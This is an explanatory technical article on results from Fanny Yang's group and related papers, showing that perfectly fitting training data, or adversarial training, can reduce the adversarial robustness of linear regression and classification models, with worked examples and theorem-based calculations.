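# Fanny Yang's Group on How Fitting Training Data Perfectly Can Hurt Robustness

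## Interpolation, robustness and the belief that the papers challenged

A machine-learning model is robust if it stays correct when someone alters its inputs in ways that shouldn't change the answer, such as adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph or putting a sticker on a stop sign. Many practitioners pursue robustness with a method that already works for accuracy. They train a very large model until it fits the training data perfectly. Two papers from Fanny Yang's group at ETH Zurich show that versions of this method can fail even when every training label is correct.

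Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved that a linear model that fits its training data perfectly can be less robust than one that a penalty keeps from doing so. Adversarial training is a common defence in which developers train a model on maliciously altered examples. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, showed that it can produce a less robust model than ordinary training if data are scarce and the alterations remove information about the class.

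### One example, two parameters

A problem small enough to solve by hand can illustrate the ideas behind both results. Suppose that a quantity $y$ always equals the first of two measurements, $x_1$, and that the second, $x_2$, is irrelevant. A linear model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and training must find both parameters from a single example, $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 1$. The label follows the true rule exactly, so the data are noiseless. The model is overparameterized because it has more parameters ($d = 2$) than training examples ($n = 1$), and the ratio $d/n$ measures how overparameterized it is. Any two parameters that sum to 1 reproduce the label without error, including the true rule $(1, 0)$ and the badly wrong $(-4, 5)$. Such a perfect fit is called interpolation.

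Regularization is any device that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. Ridge regularization adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the squared size of the parameters, so that training minimizes

$$(1 - \theta_1 - \theta_2)^2 + \lambda(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2).$$

Both parameters then equal $1/(2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ they are 1/3 each, and the model predicts 2/3 for the training example, whose label is 1. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches $(1/2, 1/2)$. This is the min-norm interpolator, the smallest parameter vector that fits the data perfectly.

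Early stopping, or ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum, has much the same effect. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Starting from $(0, 0)$, it raises both parameters equally and ends at $(1/2, 1/2)$. Stopping it at $(1/3, 1/3)$ gives the same model as setting $\lambda = 1$.

The unpenalized loss does not favour $(1/2, 1/2)$ over $(1, 0)$. The preference comes from the algorithm, and researchers call it implicit bias. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero always ends at the min-norm interpolator. In classification, when a linear boundary separates the two classes, scaling up the parameters always lowers the usual logistic loss, so the parameters grow without end. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*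 that the direction of the parameters still converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. This classifier has the same role in classification as the min-norm interpolator has in regression, a parallel drawn in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory. The convergence is very slow, so a classifier can keep changing long after it has stopped making training errors.

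### Why regularization looked redundant

Statistics textbooks long taught that a model with zero training error has fitted the noise in its sample and will predict badly on new data. They described test error as a U-shaped curve, with the best model at an intermediate size. Large neural networks did not follow this pattern. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed a curve that accounts for both observations, which they called double descent. They fitted models with increasing numbers of random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, just enough for a perfect fit. With more features, it fell again, to below its lowest point before the peak.

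Their explanation depends on which perfect fit the training procedure picks. At the peak, the model can only just pass through all the training points, and the resulting function is erratic. With more parameters, there are many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest norm is smoother. In their example with ten data points, the scaled norm of the parameters was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, though both functions went through every point.

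Deep networks show the pattern too. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues gave wrong labels to 15% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Beyond the peak, wider networks made fewer test errors, even though they also fitted the wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of models, those barely large enough to fit their data.

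In linear regression one can see why the noise does so little harm. Take inputs whose $d$ coordinates are independent and equally variable, a true parameter vector of length 1, and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For $d$ larger than $n$, the expected squared error of the min-norm interpolator is then roughly

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right) + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d - n}.$$

The first term is bias. The $n$ examples reveal only $n$ of the $d$ directions, so the interpolator misses the part of the truth that lies in the others, which is exactly half in the two-parameter problem above. No penalty can recover that part. The second term is variance, the error from noise, and it vanishes as $d/n$ grows. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain that with more parameters, the smallest solution can spread the fit more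 thinly across them. A big enough model therefore seems to regularize itself. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found realistic cases in which the best ridge penalty is zero or even negative.

This belief was never a general theorem. For noisy data whose input coordinates vary equally, Hastie and colleagues proved that a well-chosen positive penalty beats the min-norm interpolator at every value of $d/n$. They found $\lambda \to 0$ to be best when the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The defensible version of the belief was that the benefit of regularization fades as models become very overparameterized.

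Double descent has since come to look less strange and less common. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) reproduces it with simple linear models and argues that decades-old theory explains it. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. But this debate is only about test inputs that nobody has tampered with.

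### Standard and robust risk

Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that training produces and $\theta^\star$ for the true ones. The standard risk is the expected loss on fresh, unaltered inputs $X$:

$$R(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_X\, \ell\big(\langle\hat\theta, X\rangle, \langle\theta^\star, X\rangle\big).$$

The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum that a linear model computes. In regression the loss $\ell$ is the squared difference between its two arguments. In classification it is 1 if their signs disagree and 0 otherwise, and the standard risk is then the standard error, the share of inputs that the model misclassifies. For the robust risk, an adversary first alters each input in the worst permitted way:

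$$R_\epsilon(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_X \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}(\epsilon)} \ell\big(\langle\hat\theta, X + \delta\rangle, \langle\theta^\star, X\rangle\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(\epsilon)$ is the set of permitted changes and $\epsilon$ limits their size. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives back the standard risk.

Both papers evaluate models under consistent perturbations, which leave the true label unchanged. If the adversary could change the true label, some loss of robustness would be unavoidable and could not be attributed to the training method. With consistent perturbations, the true rule makes no errors, even under attack. A perfectly robust linear model therefore exists, and the question is why training does not find it.

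Adversarial training brings the adversary into the training objective. It replaces each example by its worst permitted alteration and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}(\epsilon)} L(\theta;\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i),$$

where $L$ is a smooth training loss such as the logistic loss.

If an adversary shifts the irrelevant measurement $x_2$ in the two-parameter problem by up to $\epsilon$, the true answer doesn't change, but the min-norm interpolator's prediction moves by up to $\epsilon/2$. The prediction of the ridge solution with $\lambda = 1$ moves by only up to $\epsilon/3$, but this solution also reduces the weight on the useful measurement from 1/2 to 1/3. The 2021 theorem on ridge regression shows whether this trade-off is worthwhile in high dimensions.

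### Robust overfitting in deep networks

Experiments had already given reason to doubt that the lessons about standard risk also apply to robust risk. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers adversarially and tracked their robust error on test images throughout training. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversary could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range and used ten gradient steps to search for the worst change. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

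| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The low points somewhat overstate the benefit of early stopping, since Rice and colleagues used the test set to find them. To check this, they held out 1,000 training images for a smaller CIFAR-10 network and used those to decide when to stop. This gave a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at the best stopping point according to the test set, so practitioners can benefit from early stopping without using the test set.

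Most other remedies did worse than early stopping alone. On the same smaller network, a penalty on squared parameter size left the robust error at 55.2% when training ran to the end. Modifying the training images with cutout or mixup left it at 48.8% and 49.1%, respectively. Only many extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, brought a clear further improvement, to 40.2%. So although ridge regularization and early stopping are closely related in linear regression, they are not interchangeable in deep networks.

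Wider networks were more robust, and robust error followed its own double-descent curve as width increased. But networks of every width lost robustness late in training, whereas double descent might suggest that large enough networks would not. Early stopping, which was thought to be pointless for models this large, lowered robust error by eight percentage points on CIFAR-10.

### Why take the noise away?

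Label noise could explain why fitting training data perfectly hurts robustness. A network that perfectly fits a mislabelled photograph has to give wrong answers in a small region around it. New photographs rarely fall in that region, so the standard error barely rises, but an adversary can push a nearby image into it. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found mislabelled images in widely used data sets and identified label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, though removing the bad labels did not by itself make networks robust. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, later proved that in linear regression on noisy data, a perfect fit that does not harm standard risk can still harm adversarial robustness.

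In the cases Donhauser and colleagues study, regularization improves robustness even when the data is noiseless. There are two reasons to expect otherwise. First, if regularization helped only by reducing the effect of noise, it should stop helping once the noise is gone, so noiseless data tests that explanation directly. Donhauser and colleagues give the second reason. When the min-norm interpolator does badly on noiseless data, a preference for small parameters seems wrong for the problem, and a larger $\lambda$, which strengthens that preference, should only make things worse. Nakkiran and colleagues had earlier found a hint that noise was not the only cause, when they saw a marked peak in robust error as adversarially trained networks grew, without any label noise.

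Yang (2022) explained the reasoning behind this approach in *Prospects and perils of interpolating models*, presented at a Mathematical Sciences Research Institute workshop on 9 March 2022. Yang listed several possible causes of the odd behaviour of neural networks under attack: noise may affect robust risk differently, the optimization is non-convex, and the robust solution may be complicated. The same behaviour appears in linear models on noiseless data, where none of these causes is present.

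The talk covered both the "prospects" and the "perils" of interpolation. The first half, on the prospects, dealt with noisy data and a true rule that depends on very few inputs. In this setting, the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute parameter values) favours such rules most strongly, but its error shrinks only as slowly as $\sigma^2/\log(d/n)$. Interpolators that favour them less strongly, based on norms between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, can reach errors close to order $1/n$, although the proof needs a very large $d$. The second half, on the perils, was entirely about robustness.

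### Attacks across the signal and attacks along it

The adversary can make different perturbations in the two papers. In the 2021 paper, consistent perturbations are at right angles to the true signal ($\langle\theta^\star, \delta\rangle = 0$), because in regression any movement along $\theta^\star$ would change the correct answer. In the two-parameter problem, the adversary can therefore change $x_2$ but not $x_1$. The motivation for this restriction comes from image attacks too faint for a person to notice.

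Classification allows a wider range of perturbations, because only the sign of the true output has to stay the same. In the linear model of the 2023 paper, the first coordinate of an input is $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the remaining coordinates are random values unrelated to the class. The adversary shifts the first coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon < r/2$. If $r = 12$, for instance, a shift of 4.5 can reduce the first coordinate from 6 to 1.5 without changing the class. Clarysse and colleagues call this a directed attack. Their examples from photography are a small black square over part of the object, poor lighting, and motion blur on a flying bird. A person can see these changes and still identify the object.

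The papers also make different comparisons. Donhauser and colleagues compare a perfect fit with a regularized one. In their theorem, Clarysse and colleagues compare adversarial training with ordinary training, and both classifiers fit their training data perfectly.

For a linear model, the damage from an attack perpendicular to the signal depends on the model's weights on irrelevant directions, and shrinking those weights does no harm in itself. An attack along the signal does damage in proportion to the weight on the one informative coordinate. Adversarial training lowers that weight relative to the others, and with few training examples it can lower it so far that the classifier makes more errors under attack than it would with standard training.

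## Ridge regression on data without noise

The first theorem of Donhauser and colleagues is about a very plain learning problem. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Such inputs are called isotropic, because they vary equally in every direction. Each label is exactly $y_i = \langle\theta^\star, x_i\rangle$, where the true vector $\theta^\star$ has length 1. Ridge regression then picks

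$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - \langle\theta, x_i\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

and $n$ and $d$ both grow without limit while $d/n$ approaches a fixed ratio $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the data determine $\theta^\star$ completely and the interpolator makes no errors, so only $\gamma > 1$ is of interest. The adversary's changes are again at right angles to $\theta^\star$, with a length of at most $\epsilon$. In the simulations $\epsilon$ is 0.4, which is small: an input with 4,000 coordinates has a length of about 63.

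The model trains on unaltered examples, which may seem odd in a paper about robustness. Adversarial training doesn't suit this problem, though. If the training adversary can move inputs in any direction, its best attack adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|$ to the absolute error on every example, and the training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|y_i - \langle\theta, x_i\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

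Expanding the square gives the ordinary loss, a ridge penalty with $\lambda = \epsilon^2$, and a cross term. No model can bring their sum to zero, so adversarial training is already a form of regularization and never yields an interpolator. Restricting the training adversary to consistent perturbations would create a different problem, because the restriction itself reveals the direction of $\theta^\star$.

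### The theorem

Split the estimate into the part that lies along $\theta^\star$ and the part at right angles to it, $\Pi_\perp\hat\theta$. On a fresh input $X$ the model is off by $\langle X, \hat\theta - \theta^\star\rangle$ before any attack. The adversary can push the prediction further in whichever direction it is already wrong, by up to $\epsilon\|\Pi_\perp\hat\theta\|$. The robust risk is therefore the average of

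$$\big(|\langle X, \hat\theta - \theta^\star\rangle| + \epsilon\|\Pi_\perp\hat\theta\|\big)^2.$$

For Gaussian inputs the unattacked error has standard deviation $\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|$, and its absolute value averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that. So the robust risk depends on only two numbers, the distance from the truth and the length of the right-angle part. Donhauser and colleagues used random matrix theory to find the limits of both. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability 1,

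$$R_\epsilon(\hat\theta_\lambda) \to \mathcal{R}_\lambda + 2\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_\lambda\,\mathcal{P}_\lambda} + \epsilon^2\mathcal{P}_\lambda.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\lambda$ is the limit of the standard risk and $\mathcal{P}_\lambda$ the limit of $\|\Pi_\perp\hat\theta_\lambda\|^2$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\lambda = \lambda^2 m'(-\lambda) + \sigma^2\gamma\big(m(-\lambda) - \lambda m'(-\lambda)\big), \qquad \mathcal{P}_\lambda = \mathcal{R}_\lambda - \lambda^2 m(-\lambda)^2.$$

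On noiseless data the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is zero, so the second term of $\mathcal{R}_\lambda$ drops out. The function $m$ has the explicit form

$$m(-\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\gamma-1-\lambda)^2 + 4\gamma\lambda} + \gamma - 1 - \lambda}{2\gamma\lambda},$$

and $m'$ is the derivative of $m$ with respect to its argument (here $-\lambda$, not $\lambda$). The name of $m$ is the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law, the law that describes how much a large random sample varies in each of its principal directions. If $s$ denotes those variances, $m(-\lambda)$ is the average of $1/(s + \lambda)$ over all $d$ directions. The quantity $\lambda m(-\lambda)$ then has a simple meaning: it is the share of the true signal that ridge regression fails to recover. It rises from $1 - 1/\gamma$ when $\lambda$ is close to zero to 1 when $\lambda$ is infinite.

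### Why a small penalty helps

Expanding the two limits for small $\lambda$ on noiseless data gives

$$\mathcal{R}_\lambda \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{\lambda^2}{(\gamma-1)^3}, \qquad \mathcal{P}_\lambda \approx \frac{\gamma - 1}{\gamma^2} - \frac{2\lambda}{\gamma^2}.$$

A small penalty $\lambda$ raises the standard risk in proportion to $\lambda^2$, but it shrinks the orthogonal part in proportion to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, its square is 0.0001, so at first the increase in standard risk is negligible compared with the reduction in the orthogonal part.

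This happens because every ridge solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs and so lies in the $n$-dimensional space that they span. Without noise, the min-norm interpolator is the point in that space closest to $\theta^\star$. Since the distance to $\theta^\star$ is at its minimum there, a small step away hardly changes it. But the interpolator doesn't minimize the right-angle part, which starts to shrink as soon as $\lambda$ rises above 0. The same happens in the two-parameter problem from the previous section, where raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 increases the standard risk from 0.500 to 0.501 (for inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1) and reduces the squared weight on the irrelevant measurement from 0.250 to 0.227.

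Putting both expansions into the theorem shows that, at $\lambda = 0$, the robust risk changes at the rate

$$-\frac{2}{\gamma^2}\left(\epsilon^2 + \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{\pi}}\right)$$

per unit of $\lambda$. This is negative whenever $\epsilon > 0$ and $\gamma > 1$, so some positive penalty always beats the interpolator. Donhauser and colleagues give their intuitive explanation for attacks that are "large enough", but the effect needs no minimum strength. With $\epsilon = 0$ the rate is zero, which is why the benefit doesn't appear in the standard risk.

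It also shows that a preference for small parameters isn't necessarily wrong for this problem, even if the min-norm interpolator has high robust risk. The interpolator is still the best available choice for a different measure of error.

### A worked example

This example uses $\gamma = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$. Donhauser and colleagues do not print the figures below, which are calculated from their theorem. At $\lambda = 3$, the formula for $m$ simplifies because $\gamma - 1 - \lambda$ is zero. The formula gives $\lambda m(-\lambda) = \sqrt{48}/8 \approx 0.866$, so the model recovers about 0.134 of the signal.

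| | Interpolator ($\lambda \to 0$) | Ridge ($\lambda = 3$) | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the true signal | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0 |
| Squared length of the right-angle part | 0.188 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Standard risk | 0.750 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Robust risk | 1.019 | 0.955 | 1 |

The penalty raises standard risk by 0.058 and lowers robust risk by 0.064. The best penalty for these values is about 3.6, but it improves on $\lambda = 3$ by less than 0.001.

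The last column helps in judging the size of the gain. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1, with or without an attack, because it ignores its input. Under attack, the interpolator does worse than this model, and the best ridge model does only slightly better. Much of the effect of ridge regression here is to move the model's predictions towards zero.

In one sense, shrinkage accounts for all of the gain. The interpolator is the closest point to $\theta^\star$ in the space of the training inputs, so no other vector in that space is better aligned with $\theta^\star$. The ridge solution lies in the same space and is very slightly worse aligned. Its component at right angles to $\theta^\star$ is 1.80 times as long as its component along $\theta^\star$, against 1.73 times for the interpolator. Ridge regression therefore identifies the relevant inputs no better than the interpolator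 does, and its solution is more robust only because it is shorter. Training the interpolator and then halving every parameter does better than ridge regression, with a robust risk of about 0.945. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the halved model doesn't fit its training data either.

How much this matters depends on $\gamma$. With the attack still at 0.4, the theorem gives:

| $\gamma$ | Best $\lambda$ | Robust risk of the interpolator | Robust risk with the best $\lambda$ |
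|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.766 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.019 | 0.955 |
| 10 | infinite | 1.096 | 1.000 |

At $\gamma = 2$ the best model is far more useful than the zero predictor, and the gain from regularization is real but small. At $\gamma = 10$ the gain is the largest of the three, and it comes entirely from giving up. One can find the point where this happens by looking at very large penalties. The model is then a short vector whose weight on the signal is some small number $p$ and whose right-angle part has length about $p\sqrt{\gamma}$. Its robust risk is roughly

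$$1 - 2p + \epsilon p\sqrt{\frac{8\gamma}{\pi}}.$$

The second term is the benefit of learning a little of the signal, and the third is the damage an adversary can do through the irrelevant directions learned with it. They balance at $\gamma = \pi/(2\epsilon^2)$, which is about 9.8 when $\epsilon$ is 0.4. Beyond that ratio the zero predictor is at least locally optimal, so learning a little makes the model worse. The finding that very overparameterized models need stronger regularization is therefore correct, but at the highest ratios there is too little data for any ridge model to be both useful and robust.

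### Simulations

The theorem describes a limit, and Donhauser and colleagues checked it on finite data sets. They drew 1,000 training examples, varied $d$ up to about six times that number, and trained the interpolators with 2,000 steps of gradient descent from zero. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the measured risks were close to the theoretical curves, both for noiseless labels and for labels with noise of variance 0.2. In both cases, the interpolator had higher robust risk than the best ridge model even when $d$ was well above $n$. With noiseless labels, the two models showed no gap in standard risk.

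*Surprising benefits of ridge regularization for noiseless regression*, an earlier workshop poster on the regression result by Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, plots robust risk against the penalty for $\gamma$ = 2.0, 2.8 and 4.5. The best penalty is positive in all three cases and increases with $\gamma$.

These comparisons use the best possible $\lambda$, which the experimenters found from the true risk. Somebody with only a data set would have to estimate it, usually by checking predictions on held-out examples. If those examples were unaltered and noiseless, this method would select no penalty, because the interpolator has the lowest error on them. The held-out examples would have to include attacks for the method to select a suitable $\lambda$.

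The result is also relevant without a malicious adversary. Suppose the mean of the test inputs differs from that of the training inputs by a vector orthogonal to $\theta^\star$ and of length at most $\epsilon$. This could happen if a measuring instrument drifts in a way that is irrelevant to the target. Donhauser and colleagues show that the risk on the shifted data never exceeds the robust risk. The theorem also extends to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, although the simple formulas above apply only to the isotropic case.

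### Is it interpolation, or this interpolator?

The theorem compares one interpolator with its regularized versions, on one kind of data. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, object that such results leave open whether some other interpolator would be robust. (This is Yuhong Yang of Tsinghua University, not Fanny Yang.)

On noiseless linear data, the true rule $\theta^\star$ fits every training example exactly and has a robust risk of zero. If it depends on very few inputs, the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm will typically recover it from far fewer than $d$ noiseless examples. So the 2021 theorem is about the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights, not about all interpolators. That interpolator matters because gradient descent converges to it.

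Peng and Yang prove something about all interpolators at once, for noisy data. In their setting $Y = f^*(X) + \xi$, where $X$ lies in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, $\xi$ is random noise and $f^*$ can be any function with a given degree of smoothness $\beta$. An adversary can move a test input by up to $r$ in any direction, including directions that change the true answer. They ask how small the robust risk can be for the best estimator when $f^*$ is the least favourable function. Without any requirement to interpolate, it is of order

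$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term is the cost of the attack and the second the ordinary cost of learning from $n$ examples. For estimators that have to come within $\delta$ of every training label, a third term appears:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i - x\| \le r}\big(|\xi_i| - \delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The term arises because the adversary can move a test input $x$ onto any training input within distance $r$, where an interpolator must reproduce the label, including its noise. The adversary will choose the training input with the largest noise. This is possible however the function behaves between the training points, so the same bound applies to neural networks that fit noisy data closely.

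For a perfect fit ($\delta = 0$) and Gaussian noise, the size of the extra term depends on $nr^d$, roughly the number of training inputs within distance $r$ of a given point. When $nr^d$ is small, the extra term is of the same order. When $nr^d$ is of order 1, the risk no longer tends to zero as $n$ grows. When $nr^d$ grows faster than $\log n$, the risk grows too, until the interpolator does worse than always predicting zero. Allowing $\delta$ of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ removes the extra term, because hardly any noise value is larger than that.

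In one of their simulations (Case 1), the true function is $x^3 - x$ on the interval from $-2$ to 2, the noise has variance 0.5 and there are 80 training examples. The figures are medians over 100 repetitions.

| Estimator | Loss without attack | Loss with $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within about 0.9 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
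| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel (exact fit) | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour (exact fit) | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network (exact fit) | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows isolate the effect best. Their estimators are the same function except at the 80 training inputs. A new input almost never coincides with one of these, so the three losses without an attack are equal. An adversary who can move inputs by 0.05 can reach those points, and under this attack the loss triples from the first row to the third. The neural network's figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 2.155.

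More data can increase the loss, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In another simulation with $r = 0.1$, increasing the number of examples from 80 to 300 reduced the ordinary local polynomial's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel interpolator's loss from 1.233 to 2.246. With more training points, the adversary can reach more noisy labels.

They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 examples. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its standard error measure rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its loss under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. With all seven predictors, the loss under attack grew less. This fits the theory, in which training points are further apart in higher dimensions. But that distance also limits how much the theory can explain. The critical attack size is of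 order $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.997, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel. The attacks used by Rice and colleagues changed each pixel by only 8/255, or 0.03. The comparison is rough because photographs fill only a small part of the cube, contrary to what the proof assumes, but the bound gives little reason to blame interpolation for the fragility of image classifiers.

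Peng and Yang's bound does not reproduce the 2021 result either. If every $\xi_i$ is zero, the third term vanishes, and the bound no longer separates interpolators from other estimators. Their theorem needs noise, unlike the ridge theorem, but it applies to every interpolator rather than only one.

### When the noise does the damage

Hao and Zhang also study the min-norm interpolator in linear models, and show that noise can have a much larger effect. Their inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. This is the standard setting for benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels perfectly and its standard risk still tends to zero as $n$ grows. They prove that, unless the noise is very small, the same model's adversarial risk tends to infinity for an attack of any fixed size.

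Both results come from the weak directions. The interpolator fits the noise by placing large weights on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. A fresh input barely activates those weights, so its prediction is fine. But an adversary limited only by the length of the perturbation can move an input as far along a weak direction as along a strong one, and the large weights multiply the change. In Hao and Zhang's analysis, the squared length of the parameter vector is at least of order $n\sigma^2$ divided by the total variance of the weak directions, and this ratio grows without bound.

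Ridge regularization only partly solves the problem. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, any penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial risk bounded makes the standard risk shrink more slowly than the interpolator's, by a factor that tends to infinity. The main condition is that the signal is spread over many directions. They extend the first result, but not this one, to wide two-layer neural networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values during training.

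Hao and Zhang use "robust" differently from Donhauser and colleagues, which is why one of their remarks seems to contradict the other paper. They write that without noise, the interpolator is a projection of the true parameter and "always robust to adversarial attacks". A projection is never longer than the original vector, so the interpolator's weights cannot explode, and this is enough for Hao and Zhang to call it robust. In the example above with $\gamma = 4$, the interpolator is half as long as $\theta^\star$. Donhauser and colleagues ask whether another model would have a lower robust risk, and one does, at 0.955 against the interpolator's 1.019. Hao and Zhang call the effect in the 2021 paper "mild", which is fair compared with a risk that tends to infinity.

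With adversarial training, a perfect fit need not be harmful even when the data are noisy. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that, for moderate perturbations, a linear classifier trained adversarially on two noisy clusters of points can fit the noisy labels and still come close to the best possible standard and adversarial risk. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference from their result to the low level of noise in that setting. A more basic difference from ridge regression is that a classifier's answer depends only on the sign of its output. Shrinking all the parameters by the same factor therefore doesn't change its answers, so regularization can help only by improving the direction of the parameters.

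## Adversarially trained classifiers and early stopping

For classifiers, Donhauser and colleagues found that regularization improves the direction of the learned parameter vector. They trained logistic regression adversarially on Gaussian inputs whose class depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, so the true parameter vector is $\theta^\star = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation).

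### How a classifier fits attacked examples perfectly

Adversarial training keeps a regression model from interpolating, but a classifier can still fit its training data because it only has to output the right sign. The margin of an example is $y_i\langle\theta, x_i\rangle$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The worst $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. An example whose margin exceeds this amount is safe from every permitted attack. The data are robustly separable if some $\theta$ makes every training example safe, which is easier with more parameters.

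As in ordinary training, the logistic loss keeps falling as such a $\theta$ grows, and a ridge penalty limits this growth. Donhauser and colleagues minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i\langle\theta, x_i + \delta\rangle}\big) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, $\theta$ gets longer, and the examples with the smallest margins account for more of the loss. For example, two attacked examples with margins of 1 and 2 when $\theta$ has length 1 have losses of 0.31 and 0.13. If $\theta$ is ten times as long, the margins are 10 and 20, and the first loss is about 22,000 times the second. Reducing the total loss then depends almost entirely on raising the smallest margin. In the limit $\lambda \to 0$, the direction of $\theta$ becomes that of the robust max-margin classifier, the shortest vector that gives every training example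 a margin of at least 1 under the worst attack.

A regularized classifier can also classify every attacked training example correctly. In simulations with $n = 1{,}000$, $d = 8{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, reducing $\lambda$ far below the value at which robust training accuracy reached 100% made the classifier substantially worse on fresh data. So in classification, part of the damage comes from lowering the training loss further when no training errors remain. Regularization also reduced the standard error here, unlike in noiseless ridge regression.

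### What Theorem 4.1 establishes

Donhauser and colleagues evaluate the classifiers under consistent perturbations, which do not change the first coordinate. Two quantities then determine the robust error. The first is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^\star$, which also determines the standard error. A classifier 18 degrees off misclassifies 10% of unaltered inputs. The second is $\epsilon\|\Pi_\perp\theta\|_1/\|\theta\|$, which measures how far an attack can move the output relative to how much the output normally varies.

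Theorem 4.1 gives the exact limits of the standard and robust errors as $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n \to \gamma$, both for any $\lambda > 0$ and for the robust max-margin classifier. The attack has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ because the absolute values of a unit vector's entries can sum to as much as $\sqrt{d}$. The proof replaces the large random data matrix with two random vectors, which leaves an optimization problem with six unknowns, or seven when $\lambda \to 0$. Solving this problem gives the angle and the ratio.

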